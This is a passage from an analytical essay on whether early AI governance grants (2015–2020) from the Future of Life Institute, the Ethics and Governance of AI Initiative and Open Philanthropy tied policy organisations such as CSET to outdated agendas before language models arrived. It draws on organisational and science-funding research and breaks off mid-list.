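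Most firms survive even with a tripled hazard of failure. If 10% of the firms that kept their model failed over the whole period, a tripled hazard implies that about 27% of those that changed it failed. About half of the firms had changed, so these figures are consistent with the overall failure rate of 18%. A foundation that strongly wanted its grantees to change direction might accept that risk.

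Baron and colleagues also found that firms could leave a model based on skills and interesting work fairly easily, but lost more staff when they abandoned one based on family-like loyalty. By analogy, an institute that hires capable analysts should find it easier to change subject than a campaign whose members joined for one cause. However, the campaign may last longer. None of the firms founded on loyalty failed, though the sample had only about ten.

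### Changing a subject and changing a mission

None of this measures what the firms worked on, so a firm could replace every product and still count as unchanged if it kept hiring and managing people the same way. Hannan and colleagues say companies regularly change their products without compromising their identity. The failure rates they report therefore apply to an AI policy group only if a new subject changes what its members think the group is for.

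An institute that advises governments on new technology can move from driverless cars to language models much as a company launches a new product. A group founded to ban autonomous weapons would have to change its mission to work on language models, and Hannan and Freeman considered mission the hardest thing for an organisation to change. So the second premise of the lock-in argument is more plausible for single-issue campaigns than for research institutes with broad purposes.

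Advocacy groups are a closer comparison to AI policy groups than technology firms are. Debra Minkoff's 1999 study examined how national women's and racial minority organisations in the United States changed strategy between 1955 and 1985, for example by moving between protest, advocacy and providing services. Hannan and colleagues include it in their list of tests, but think it unclear whether such changes challenged the groups' identities. A women's organisation that replaces marches with legal advice changes its methods but keeps its cause, whereas an AI policy group that redirects still writes reports and briefs officials, but about a different problem.

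Koch, Galaskiewicz and Pierson (2014), in *The Effect of Networks on Organizational Missions*, came nearer to measuring a change of agenda. They examined how changes in the services and beneficiaries named in nonprofits' mission statements related to the groups' income and ties to other organisations. Mission statements are imperfect evidence, because an organisation can rewrite its statement without changing its work, or change all its work while keeping a broad promise such as making technology benefit society. A better study would code think tanks' publications and staff time year by year, but nobody appears to have done one.

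### What it costs to move a researcher

An organisation can also change direction because its researchers do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside biomedical research money for a particular disease, population or method and invites scientists to apply. According to LSE's *Scientist-led or mission-oriented* (2019), NIH and most other science funders have long assumed that scientists will adjust their research in response.

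Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, tested that assumption by estimating how scientists responded to such calls. They responded much more when a call closely matched their ongoing work, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*. A working-paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reported that moving a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference, took four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. This implies a baseline of about $330,000 a year. In the published version, Myers still described the switching costs as large, but thought that targeted grants might more than make up for them by attracting more productive scientists.

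If AI policy researchers were as reluctant to move, redirecting a field built around weapons or court algorithms would have been expensive. But a foundation that waited until 2023 would also have had to persuade people to change direction, drawing them from trade law, cybersecurity or philosophy. The people already closest to the new problem are therefore the easiest to redirect. A lawyer who had spent five years on algorithm regulation was probably closer to language models than a trade lawyer was. A specialist in missile treaties may not have been.

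The result about productive scientists is more favourable to waiting. A large programme announced in 2023, when AI was in the news every day, might have attracted more capable people than those who entered the field in 2017, when it was still obscure.

We can learn little about policy work from Myers's dollar figure. Biomedical scientists can ignore a targeted call and seek ordinary grants in their own subject, and many have laboratories equipped for one kind of experiment. A policy analyst needs little equipment and may depend on a single funder. In 2023, officials and journalists also became interested in language models, which gave analysts reasons other than grants to move to that subject.

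Established experts can also slow a field by discouraging others from entering it. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Pierre Azoulay and colleagues studied what happened to areas of biomedical research after an eminent scientist died prematurely. The scientist's collaborators published less in the area. Outsiders published more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field.

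Generous funding for pre-LLM framings could have created leaders of this kind in AI governance. The share of early staff who changed subject would then understate lock-in, because it leaves out people who never joined the field. The effect would probably have been weaker than in biology, because a young policy field has few journals and professorships for its leaders to control.

### Restricted and unrestricted grants

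A restricted grant pays for named work, such as three reports on autonomous weapons, and the recipient needs the funder's consent to spend the money on anything else. An unrestricted grant supports the organisation as a whole. Restrictions seem the most direct cause of lock-in, but they last only as long as the grant. A three-year grant made between 2017 and 2019 ended by 2022, so it could not have tied anyone to an old subject in 2023 unless the funder renewed it.

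An organisation could also have changed direction gradually. If its three-year grants ended at evenly spaced dates, it could redirect a third of its restricted money each year. Had it started when GPT-3 came out in mid-2020, it could have redirected all of it by mid-2023.

Whether restrictions cause long-lasting lock-in therefore depends mostly on the foundation, which can also be subject to imprinting. A foundation that opened a programme on autonomous weapons in 2016 would have hired staff who knew about weapons. Those staff would have had professional reasons to renew the same grants and few reasons to propose closing their own programme.

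Unrestricted money lets an organisation change subject as soon as its leaders see a reason to, but it also lets them carry on as before. Tremblay Boire (2014) uses resource dependence theory to examine how funders can pull nonprofits away from their original purposes, which researchers call mission drift. According to this theory, organisations need resources that outsiders control, which gives those outsiders influence over them. The term "mission drift" suggests something undesirable, but if a funder had pressed a group to switch from driverless cars to language models in 2021, the drift would have been the redirection that the adaptation argument requires.

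Which kind of grant causes less lock-in depends partly on whether the funder or its grantees first notice that the problem has changed. If the funder follows the technology more closely, short restricted grants give it regular chances to ask for something new. If the grantees are better informed, restrictions only delay their change of direction.

Biomedical research again offers the best evidence on what people do with more freedom. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute gives scientists great freedom to experiment and tolerates early failure, while the NIH grants had shorter review cycles and deliverables fixed in advance. The Howard Hughes investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and their research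 changed direction in ways that suggested more exploration.

That supports flexible funding, at least for people with outstanding records, like the scientists the Howard Hughes Medical Institute picks. A donor who wanted to spend five times as much on AI governance in 2017 would have had few such records to go by. No comparable study of restricted and unrestricted grants to policy organisations seems to exist.

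### Small organisations and missing failures

Small policy organisations should find some changes easier than the Silicon Valley firms did. They have no product line to replace, and a director can reassign a staff of eight within weeks. But that makes the director's opinion more important. Founding models survived much more often under founders than under later chief executives, so an institute still run by its founder may change direction only if the founder's views change.

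The labour market also differed. Hannan and colleagues describe the market for skilled workers in Silicon Valley as extraordinarily tight, so unhappy employees could easily leave. Specialists in AI policy had fewer employers to choose from before 2020, so more of them might have stayed through a change of direction, and some might have resisted it.

The Stanford project also missed firms that failed early, because a firm had to be operating and have at least ten employees to enter the sample. Their absence makes both changing a firm's model and refusing to change it look safer than they were, and nobody can say which error is larger. Fewer than half of the 376 firms the researchers contacted took part, though some of the others had already closed, moved away or been bought.

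Any list of AI policy organisations drawn up in 2023 also leaves out those that had already closed. But a think tank's closure is less final for its donors than a firm's failure is for its shareholders. The grant is gone, but the analysts can take their knowledge and contacts to a ministry or a newer institute. A field can therefore change direction even if few of its organisations do, and counting the institutes still working on their old subjects would overstate how much of the early spending remained tied to those subjects.

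## What the first AI governance grants paid for, 2015–2020

How much needed redirecting by 2023 depends on what the early money funded. The lock-in argument assumes that it funded the agendas of the time, such as autonomous weapons and court algorithms. Three sets of grants can test this assumption: those from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, paid for mainly by Elon Musk; those from the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, which a group of American donors set up in 2017; and those Open Philanthropy made throughout the period.

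| Donor or programme | Amount | Recipients | Main framings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 round | About $7 million | 37 projects, mostly by computer scientists | Technical safety; in policy, mainly AI that exceeds human abilities |
| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, 2017–2022 | $23.3 million | 39 organisations; academic institutions received 80% of the money | Misinformation, biased algorithms, criminal justice, driverless cars |
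| Open Philanthropy, 2015–2020 | 37 grants, many of which also covered other work | Think tanks, universities, individual researchers, students | Transformative AI, national security, forecasting |

The three funding sources overlap, so their amounts can't simply be added up. Open Philanthropy paid for part of the 2015 competition. Open Philanthropy and the Initiative also both supported the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

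### The 2015 competition

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk then promised $10 million, and the institute invited proposals for the first $6 million. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* announces 37 winners from nearly 300 applicants. Most planned technical research. Thomas Dietterich, for example, wanted AI systems to detect situations they weren't designed for and act cautiously or ask for help.

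On a generous count, nine projects were about policy, strategy or forecasting. They covered three subjects:

- Long-term AI: a joint Oxford-Cambridge policy centre under the philosopher Nick Bostrom ($1.5 million), Cotton-Barratt's work on timing, Seth Baum's models of how people might build superintelligence, and the forecasting project AI Impacts ($49,310, according to Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*).
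- Work and the economy: Michael Webb's study of taxes and subsidies during a transition to full automation, and Moshe Vardi's one-day summit on AI and jobs in Washington ($69,000).
- Machines that act on their own: Heather Roff's project on keeping AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control", Peter Asaro's on who is liable when an artificial agent causes harm, and Wendell Wallach's workshops on technologies such as driverless cars, drones and weapons ($180,000).

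Only Roff's project was mainly about weapons. The 36 awards that didn't go to Bostrom's centre averaged roughly $140,000 to $150,000, or about 2% of the total each. If Roff's and Asaro's projects cost about that much, the work on autonomous machines came to about 7% of the round, compared with more than a fifth for Bostrom's centre.

The centre had a much broader subject. The Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a public record of the grant, describes policies for governments and companies to adopt before "broadly superhuman, general-purpose AI becomes feasible". The applicants noted that policy had often come after the technology in earlier cases, such as nuclear fission, and they thought that safety strategies might take decades to carry out. The Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial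 intelligence* reports that Bostrom expected the money to give Oxford the world's largest group in the area. General-purpose AI was closer to the concerns of 2023 than autonomous weapons were, but people who expected to have decades could still have been unprepared for a chatbot seven years later.

Grant records understate how much attention weapons received. In summer 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter supporting a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and its *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reports thousands of signatures. An open letter costs far less than a research centre, but many more people hear about it. Public campaigns can therefore associate a funder with a framing that receives only a few per cent of its money.

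### What an extra $1.2 million bought

Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 to the competition after reading the proposals. The institute had already ranked the applicants and would otherwise have had only $6 million to give them, so this is the closest thing to an experiment on what more money would have bought in 2015.

About eight of the 37 winners were below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Open Philanthropy reviewed their first-year reports and judged that six projects had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. So increasing the budget by about 20% did not noticeably exhaust the supply of good projects.

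But a fivefold increase, to $30 million, would have paid for nearly 160 projects at the round's average of about $190,000 each, or more than half of all applicants. Staff who read the first-round proposals thought they were strong overall, but found significantly fewer very strong ones than the institute's figures had led them to expect.

Open Philanthropy was less impressed with the policy work. It counted six policy and strategy projects, thought that at least some would have gone ahead anyway, and doubted that it would have funded any of them directly. It had low confidence in these judgements, which it based on a brief review. The published judgements may also be more favourable than its private opinions, since the institute's staff saw the text before publication and Dewey, one of the main assessors, had helped to run the competition.

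The reviewers also became more worried about relabelling, where researchers apply the label "AI safety" to work they would have done anyway. This supports a mild form of the lock-in argument's first premise. A grant for relabelled work funds an existing outdated agenda rather than creating one, and achieves little else.

But a shortage of money may have made the portfolio less relevant to LLMs. The institute told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Many of the winning projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect one graduate student to cost. Some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between rounds. Open Philanthropy says the low budgets may partly explain both these withdrawals and why the winners included relatively little work on deep learning. If so, larger grants would have attracted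 more people working on deep learning, the technology behind LLMs.

Neither funder claimed to know which approach would be useful. Open Philanthropy thought it was too early for confident expectations about research directions, so it welcomed the variety of proposals. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that the institute set aside the remaining $4 million, more than a third of the programme, for whichever areas came to look most promising.

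### The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

The Initiative had more money and focused more on AI systems already in use. It had raised $26 million by 2017. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Luminate, a foundation in eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's network, gave $10 million each. The Knight Foundation, known for supporting journalism, gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation gave $1 million. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society and the MIT Media Lab ran the Initiative together.

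The Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund gave $7.6 million to nine organisations in its first round in 2017, including $5.9 million to its two anchor institutions. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects* lists media and information quality, criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles as the three areas of work.

Each area matches a major news story of 2016. Misinformation spread on social media around the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election, ProPublica reported racial bias in software that courts used to assess defendants, and a driver died in the first fatal crash of a car on autopilot. Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated the Initiative for the research firm Caribou Digital in 2022, list all of these events as background to its creation. This match is the best evidence in any of the three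 portfolios that early money follows the problems of its day. Money first given in 2023 would presumably have followed that year's news about chatbots in the same way.

The Initiative's later grants moved away from driverless cars. It gave about $8.8 million to organisations other than the two anchors, and none of these grants was mainly about that subject, which the anchors continued to cover. Based on a rough sorting of the project descriptions, at least $2.5 million went to work on misinformation and media manipulation, and about $3 million to work on fairness, court algorithms and surveillance. Harvard's Program on International Law and Armed Conflict received $280,685, about 1% of everything the Initiative spent, to study the law on AI in war.

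Misinformation and bias were established subjects before LLMs and were still relevant in 2023. Software that writes fluent text makes misinformation easier to produce, and a model trained on biased text can repeat that bias. The work on driverless cars was harder to reuse. For example, the Berkman Klein Center's guides for regulators of autonomous vehicles would have needed almost complete rewriting to apply to a chatbot.

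How the Initiative chose its grantees probably mattered as much as its choice of subjects. It wanted to decide quickly, with what its organisers called a "Silicon Valley mindset". There were three routes to a grant:

- The anchors received five awards worth $14.5 million, or 62% of the total.
- Another 29 grants, worth $8.1 million, went to organisations that the director, Tim Hwang, and the anchors found through their own networks.
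- The only open call, on AI and the news, paid for seven small projects worth $750,000, or 3% of the total.

The Future of Life Institute considered nearly 300 applicants. A donor who relies on contacts rather than applications will tend to find organisations that already exist and have a programme. In the lock-in argument, a large, hurried donor would behave this way.

### What Caribou Digital found

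The Miami Foundation, which managed the Initiative's money, commissioned the evaluation in August 2021. Etulain and colleagues reviewed more than 200 documents, including proposals and final reports. They approached 37 people for interviews and completed 30, including 25 with grantees. They also sent a survey to 37 grantees, but only eight replied. The Initiative had never written down how its grants were supposed to produce change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct this.

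Academic institutions received 80% of the Initiative's money, though they made up only 46% of grantees. Think tanks and research organisations received 5%, advocacy groups 5%, media organisations 4% and technology companies 2%. The lock-in argument is about the risks of funding campaigning, but the Initiative funded very little of it. It also funded few of the Washington or Brussels policy specialists that the adaptation argument is about.

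The grantees produced more than 250 publications. The evaluators randomly sampled 45 academic pieces and found that 31% had five or fewer citations and 33% had at least 100. About a third of the grantees gave examples of informing governments or companies.

Ten grantees, about one in four, linked specific changes in policy or practice to their work. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Massachusetts hired a policy lawyer with its grant and contributed to bans on face surveillance in eight cities and towns. The Electronic Frontier Foundation belonged to a coalition that won a law requiring New York's police to disclose their surveillance technology. Amazon said publicly that it had built a bias test into one of its products after reading a paper from the Oxford Internet Institute. The AI Now Institute, then at New York University, reported that Canada's government had proposed impact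 assessments for automated decision systems while the institute was working on the idea.

Seven grantees, or 18%, reported only outputs such as papers and prototypes. They had received 6% of the money, about $195,000 each on average. The other 22 grantees fell in between.

Most of the examples behind these figures came from grantees, either in interviews or in reports to their funder, and grantees have an interest in describing success. The evaluators did not estimate what would have happened without the grants, so the figures do not measure the grants' effects. New York's law, for example, followed a campaign of several years, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's grant was $235,000. On the other hand, the figures may understate the effects, because some grantees had signed confidentiality agreements with technology companies and could not discuss changes they had influenced.

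Nearly all the public policy changes concerned narrow AI, and many of those in the United States were local. A Massachusetts town's ban on face surveillance benefited its residents whether or not it helped anyone regulate later systems such as ChatGPT.

Several of the Initiative's projects were still going by May 2022. A small workshop on fairness in machine learning had become an annual conference of the Association for Computing Machinery, now called FAccT. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology companies, started with $750,000 from the Initiative and had raised $25 million by the end of its grant. DigiChina, which translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, had moved from a think tank to Stanford University and found several years of new funding. CivilServant, which studies online harassment, had moved to Cornell. The Data Nutrition Project, which checks datasets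 for bias, continued with a part-time team.

Harvard and MIT apparently no longer offered the three courses they had developed. The anchors were supposed to bring the field together under "a common roof", but nobody made an official effort to connect the grantees, and one respondent called the wider field "a morass".

Some of the grants' lasting results were not tied to a particular kind of AI. A few researchers took jobs with the American government, the European Union, Google or Facebook. Access Now, a digital-rights group, credited the grants with helping it become a leader on AI in Europe, and said it was the only organisation of its kind on the European Commission's AI expert group. A seat on that group is useful whatever kind of AI the Commission decides to regulate.

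But survival doesn't show whether grantees changed direction. Caribou Digital finished its work about six months before ChatGPT's release, so it could not find out which grantees would turn to LLMs. The grants could not have stopped grantees from doing so, because nearly all dated from 2017 to 2019 and the last project ended in 2022.

### Why Open Philanthropy spent slowly

Open Philanthropy estimated that 22 of the grants it listed in 2020 were more than 90% about governance. It made 14 of those in 2020 and only eight in the previous five years. The number of grants is a poor measure of spending, because a grant for a few scholarships counts the same as one that founds a think tank. But the list shows that the programme had few governance recipients until the end of the period.

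The first of the 22 grants, made in 2016, supported Robin Hanson, who later argued for waiting. Later grants funded research at GovAI, advice to governments from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Wilson Center, and scholarships for students. Andrew Lohn and a group including the former defence official Michèle Flournoy received money for work on how hard it is to be confident that an advanced AI system is safe. Competition between great powers was a recurring subject.

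This programme was limited more by a shortage of suitable grants than by money. Luke Muehlhauser, who led it, wrote some months later that it had struggled since about 2015 to find enough grants that met its standard. When it couldn't, it preferred to spend the money elsewhere or save it. He gave three reasons.

Open Philanthropy faced a shortage of people who shared its reasons for funding AI governance. It supported this work mainly because of longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a moral priority. Muehlhauser estimated that only a few thousand people in the world would call themselves primarily longtermist, and few of those had the skills or the interest to work on AI governance. So most of the governance money went to people who did not share that view and perhaps had never heard of it.

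That would have mattered less if the funder had known what to ask them for, but Muehlhauser and his colleagues did not know which "intermediate goals", such as a particular law or treaty, would make a good outcome more likely. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing this with experienced people in the field, who disagreed even about whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer. He thought there might be less agreement than a few years before.

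Research might have settled some of these disagreements, but it was difficult to commission. Muehlhauser found it hard to define projects in which researchers who weren't longtermists could help a longtermist funder choose its goals. One critic replied that hardly anyone had seriously tried, and that the field had done few ordinary exercises such as listing possible goals or planning for different scenarios. If the critic was right, more money could have paid for the strategic work that Open Philanthropy lacked. But in Muehlhauser's experience, several capable people, including him, had tried with little success.

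He suggested that people choosing a career build credibility through many years of service in governments or companies, and use it once the right goals became clearer. This resembles the adaptation argument. He also guessed that the critical period for decisions about AI, if it came this century, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Someone who took his advice in 2021 would have had less than two years' experience when ChatGPT came out.

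### The price of sign uncertainty

Open Philanthropy cited tighter regulation in America and Europe as an example of sign uncertainty. Such regulation might reduce the risk of a catastrophe, or increase it by moving AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Speeding up AI might make politics more cooperative through economic growth, or leave too little time to prepare safeguards.

The two grants in its calculation each cost $1 million and have expected benefits of 40 and 20 units. The first therefore costs $25,000 per unit and the second $50,000, so a funder willing to pay up to $40,000 per unit would make only the first grant.

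More generally, let *p* be the probability of gaining 100 units and *q* the probability of losing 100. The expected value is then

100(*p* − *q*).

If *p* is 0.4, a funder that will pay at most $40,000 per unit needs at least 25 units from its $1 million, so it must refuse the grant once *q* is above 0.15. If it ignored harm and counted only wasted money, it would accept the grant at any value of *q*.

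The same arithmetic explains why Open Philanthropy preferred research. If a study could reveal in advance whether a project would do harm, the funder could cancel the project if so, and the expected value would rise from 20 units to 40. The study would be worth up to 20 units, as much as the original grant. Real studies are less conclusive, and Muehlhauser's experience suggests that much of this value was unattainable.

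He said he had met sign uncertainty more often in governance than in some of the funder's other areas, such as grants to machine-learning researchers for technical safety work. It was also more serious for some donors than for others. The ACLU of Massachusetts, for example, wanted to stop local governments from using face surveillance. A donor who cared about civil liberties could be fairly confident that a ban was good, but one who cared mainly about the next few centuries would have found it much harder to tell whether it helped. So Open Philanthropy's caution came partly from its goals, and a fund with shorter-term goals could reasonably spend faster.

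It is also uncertain whether waiting does more good than harm. If a cautious funder pays for no proposals, others may write them in a hurry when a policy window opens, and those proposals can be harmful too. The arithmetic leaves out this risk because it compares each grant with doing nothing.

### Twelve ideas in 2023

Muehlhauser became more willing to name goals after ChatGPT. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, recalled his earlier doubts and then wrote, "Much has changed since then". The list appeared in April, less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The ideas included:

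- licences for developing the most capable models and for assembling large groups of advanced chips
- security, safety testing and evaluation requirements for those models
- export controls on models, and security features built into chips
- reporting of AI incidents
- clearer liability for developers whose systems cause harm
- ways to shut down large computing clusters quickly

He said that the opinions were his own, not his employer's, and that he sat on the board of the AI company Anthropic, though without pay or shares. He also warned that none of the ideas had received enough scrutiny and that any of them could do more harm than good. As far as he knew, none was detailed enough for a government to adopt immediately.

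That last caveat counts against the slow approach. In Kingdon's terms, the problem had emerged and the politics had shifted, but the policy proposals were unfinished, and more early funding might have improved them.

Large-scale funding before 2020 could not easily have produced most of these drafts, however. At least eight of the 12 ideas depend on the concept of a "frontier" model or on the large computing clusters used to train one. In 2016, it was far from obvious that a few companies would spend enormous sums training general-purpose models, or that chips would be a good means of controlling those models. A lawyer hired that year to write licensing rules for AI would probably have written them for driverless cars.

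Liability is an exception. In a 2015 project, Asaro studied who should pay when software acts without supervision and harms someone. One example was a personal shopping assistant that roams the internet. Muehlhauser's list includes liability rules that deal with models "carrying out actions", so the institute had paid for work on one of the 12 questions eight years earlier, in a project that might have looked like another study of robots. Researchers could also have studied incident reporting early, since aviation already had a system to learn from.

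Muehlhauser's change of mind about American chip subsidies shows that his worry about whether a policy would help or harm was a practical one. In early 2022 he weakly favoured the subsidies. By April 2023 he weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because they might bring advanced AI sooner, though he thought further analysis could change his mind again. If Open Philanthropy had spent heavily in 2018 on a campaign for such subsidies, Muehlhauser, its programme director, would later have doubted that winning was worthwhile.

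In a later post, *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser argued that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included export controls on chips, company safety policies and the draft code of practice for the EU AI Act. This fits the adaptation argument's claim that experience takes time to build. But he had helped fund the field he was describing, and supporting dozens of people might not have taken five times the budget.

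Berger and Oehlsen gave a similar account of the early years in a 2025 essay. They wrote that few interventions were obviously good, so Open Philanthropy had concentrated on academic research, new institutions and training. Many grantees disagreed with one another about what the risks were, which Berger and Oehlsen considered "a feature of our approach, not a bug". Funders can easily make an old strategy look wiser in retrospect, and the essay led up to an appeal for other donors to join. However, Open Philanthropy had given much the same reasons in 2020, when it could not have known how things would turn out.

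### More of the same, or something else

If Open Philanthropy had received five times the budget in 2016 and kept its standards, it would probably have left most of the extra money unspent, because it already had more than it could find suitable grants for. To spend the rest, it would have had to lower its standards, hire more staff to look for grants, or fund advocacy without knowing whether it would help or do harm. Hiring staff looks like the best of these options, since Muehlhauser said the programme's annual spending depended partly on how much staff time it could devote to finding grant opportunities.

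With more money, the Future of Life Institute would at first have funded more projects like the ones it had already chosen, and then weaker ones. But it could also have offered larger grants, which might have kept the deep-learning teams in the competition. Its policy money was unusually concentrated, so the effect of extra funding would have depended heavily on whether the next $1.5 million went to a second centre for long-term AI or to ten more projects like Roff's.

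University endowments and research trusts would have made other choices. The Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015) describes the Leverhulme Trust's gift for a new centre at Cambridge. That gift was larger than the institute's entire first round of grants. It paid for a broad academic programme, which was less likely than a campaign to become outdated or to have a bill ready for a minister.

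A large new donor in 2017 would probably have resembled the Initiative more than Open Philanthropy. Most wealthy people new to a field have no specialist staff, want to see results within a few years, and trust famous universities. If such a donor had divided another $100 million the way the Initiative divided its money, about $62 million would have gone to Harvard's internet centre and the MIT Media Lab, $3 million to winners of an open competition, and $1 million to the law of armed conflict. The risk of lock-in would then have depended more on what the staff of two universities chose to study next than on a large body of weapons experts.

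## How organisations founded before 2020 responded to language models

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million to start Jason Matheny's AI policy think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). That was nearly twice what the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative spent combined. The later history of CSET and five other organisations founded between 2014 and 2018 is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether early money kept funding early agendas.

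All six organisations were working on LLMs by the end of 2023, but that alone doesn't show that they redirected. They could have relabelled existing work or applied an old concern to LLMs, as when a group that checked court software for racial bias checks a chatbot for it. Applying an old concern takes new research but leaves the group's view of the problem largely unchanged. A group redirects more fully when it takes up questions that hardly arose with narrow AI, such as whether a company should have to test a general-purpose model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

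### CSET's founding agenda

Matheny had run the US intelligence services' research agency. His first colleagues included a former CIA China analyst, a former Pentagon cyber planner and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied China's AI industry in Beijing.

In *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy wrote that it expected governments to act on AI more often, with results that would depend on "details that are difficult to foresee today". It therefore paid for advisers instead of a particular policy. It also thought that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, had argued in *Technology Roulette* that superiority does not prevent accidents, or dangers that arise only when many systems interact. Open Philanthropy's examples of dangers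 from interaction were arms races and the pressure to strike first.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons why the grant might go wrong. People might understand advanced AI too poorly for anyone to give useful advice about it. CSET might also do harm by drawing attention to AI and security and so bringing about regulation too early. These two risks correspond to the mild and severe versions of the lock-in argument's fourth premise. Open Philanthropy also said that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left.

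CSET did not start with autonomous weapons. In July 2019, Toner said in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) that these weapons received too much attention. She expected AI to change armed forces much as electricity had, through communications, transport and supply chains as well as weapons. So more than three years before ChatGPT, the staff of the best-funded new organisation in the field rejected the framing that appears most often in the lock-in argument.

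Other parts of the early agenda were more typical of their time. Toner suggested replacing "AI" with "advanced statistics" in any sentence about policy to see whether it still made sense. She argued that because researchers shared nearly everything online, the United States could not keep AI within its borders as it could a rocket design. She allowed that a specific trained model might be an exception. That exception matters far more now that a few companies spend huge sums on models and keep the most capable ones on their own computers.

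CSET's first studies looked at the skilled people, data and computing power needed for AI progress. Wiblin reports Toner's recollection that in 2019 people in Washington saw skilled immigration as good for the economy but only a risk for national security. CSET argued that it also had security benefits, because immigrants make up a large part of the American technology workforce. In January 2022, the Biden administration made it easier for some foreign graduates and specialists to work in the country, and CSET pointed out that it had recommended such changes in 2019 and 2020. This doesn't prove that CSET influenced the decision, and the second Trump administration has since discouraged skilled immigration. But the research didn't become outdated when LLMs arrived, because companies need engineers whether they are building chatbots or driverless cars.

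### CSET's work on language models

CSET published its first major study of a language model in May 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT came out. Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021) wanted to know whether GPT-3 could write disinformation. OpenAI gave them free access to the model, which the public could not yet use. They tested it on six tasks from real disinformation campaigns:

- Writing many short messages on one theme, such as denying climate change. GPT-3 excelled with little human help.
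- Turning a headline into a longer story with a particular slant. It did well, and further training made the results more consistent.
- Rewriting news articles to favour one side. It did reasonably well in a small test.
- Inventing conspiracy theories. It easily copied the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, but the researchers could not tell how followers would react.
- Writing messages to divide religious or ethnic groups. With a human editor it produced credible ones within minutes, some of them racist.
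- Changing people's opinions. After survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, the share opposed to sanctions on China doubled.

The last result is based on survey answers, which give little indication of how long the change lasted. CSET concluded that GPT-3 would help propagandists produce much more text but would not replace them. It advised platforms and governments to target fake accounts, because it saw little prospect of reliably telling machine-written text from human writing.

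CSET's researchers had to learn how to prompt and train a new kind of system, and most of their results would have been impossible with narrow AI. But their concern about disinformation was old. Their main example of a disinformation campaign was Russia's interference in the 2016 American election, which had also helped to inspire the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. CSET was studying a different technology but still treated AI as a matter of national security.

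The study was also a small part of CSET's output. By late 2021, The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, counted more than 120 CSET reports, on subjects including military AI and robotics patents. In 2022, CSET followed the GPT-3 study with webinars and reports forecasting how people might misuse language models for propaganda.

Some of the most useful work for officials who suddenly needed to understand LLMs was very simple. CSET published an explainer on the differences between generative AI, LLMs and foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses). Toner said in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* that the explainer directly affected which terms a government agency chose for an influential policy document. A newcomer could have written the same explainer. The agency may have been more likely to read and trust it because it came from CSET, though Toner's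 account doesn't establish this.

CSET was slower to take up the question of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Soon after becoming interim executive director in September 2025, Toner said that most of her staff were not "AGI-pilled" (convinced that such AI was coming soon and would change everything). CSET had held a workshop that July on AI that automates AI research, and was hiring someone to work on the most advanced models. Toner said the gap between systems researchers could test and hypothetical future ones had once been too wide for CSET's methods, but had narrowed over the previous two years.

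CSET looks like a mild case of imprinting. Matheny's team recruited intelligence analysts, China specialists and data scientists, who were good at measuring what already existed. Their skills made CSET credible in Washington, but probably also slower to study systems that didn't exist yet. In September 2026, CSET's *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* advertised a post studying how the United States, its allies and its competitors can use AI effectively. That description would have fitted CSET's agenda in 2019. Toner remained in demand, and CSET reports that she testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026.

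### Later grants and government jobs

Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, bringing its total to about $102 million. Both grants were for general support, so CSET could choose its own subjects. Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny as director, told The Hoya that the first grant had been "basically a risk" and that the latest was a "validation".

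By August 2021, Matheny had left for the White House. Open Philanthropy had said that his departure would make it reconsider its support, but it renewed that support for three years. The renewal suggests that CSET no longer depended on its founder, though it doesn't show that the organisation would have survived a worse departure.

The founding plan had included preparing people for important policy jobs, and several soon got them:

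- Matheny worked on technology and national security at the White House, and in 2022 became chief executive of RAND, a much larger research organisation.
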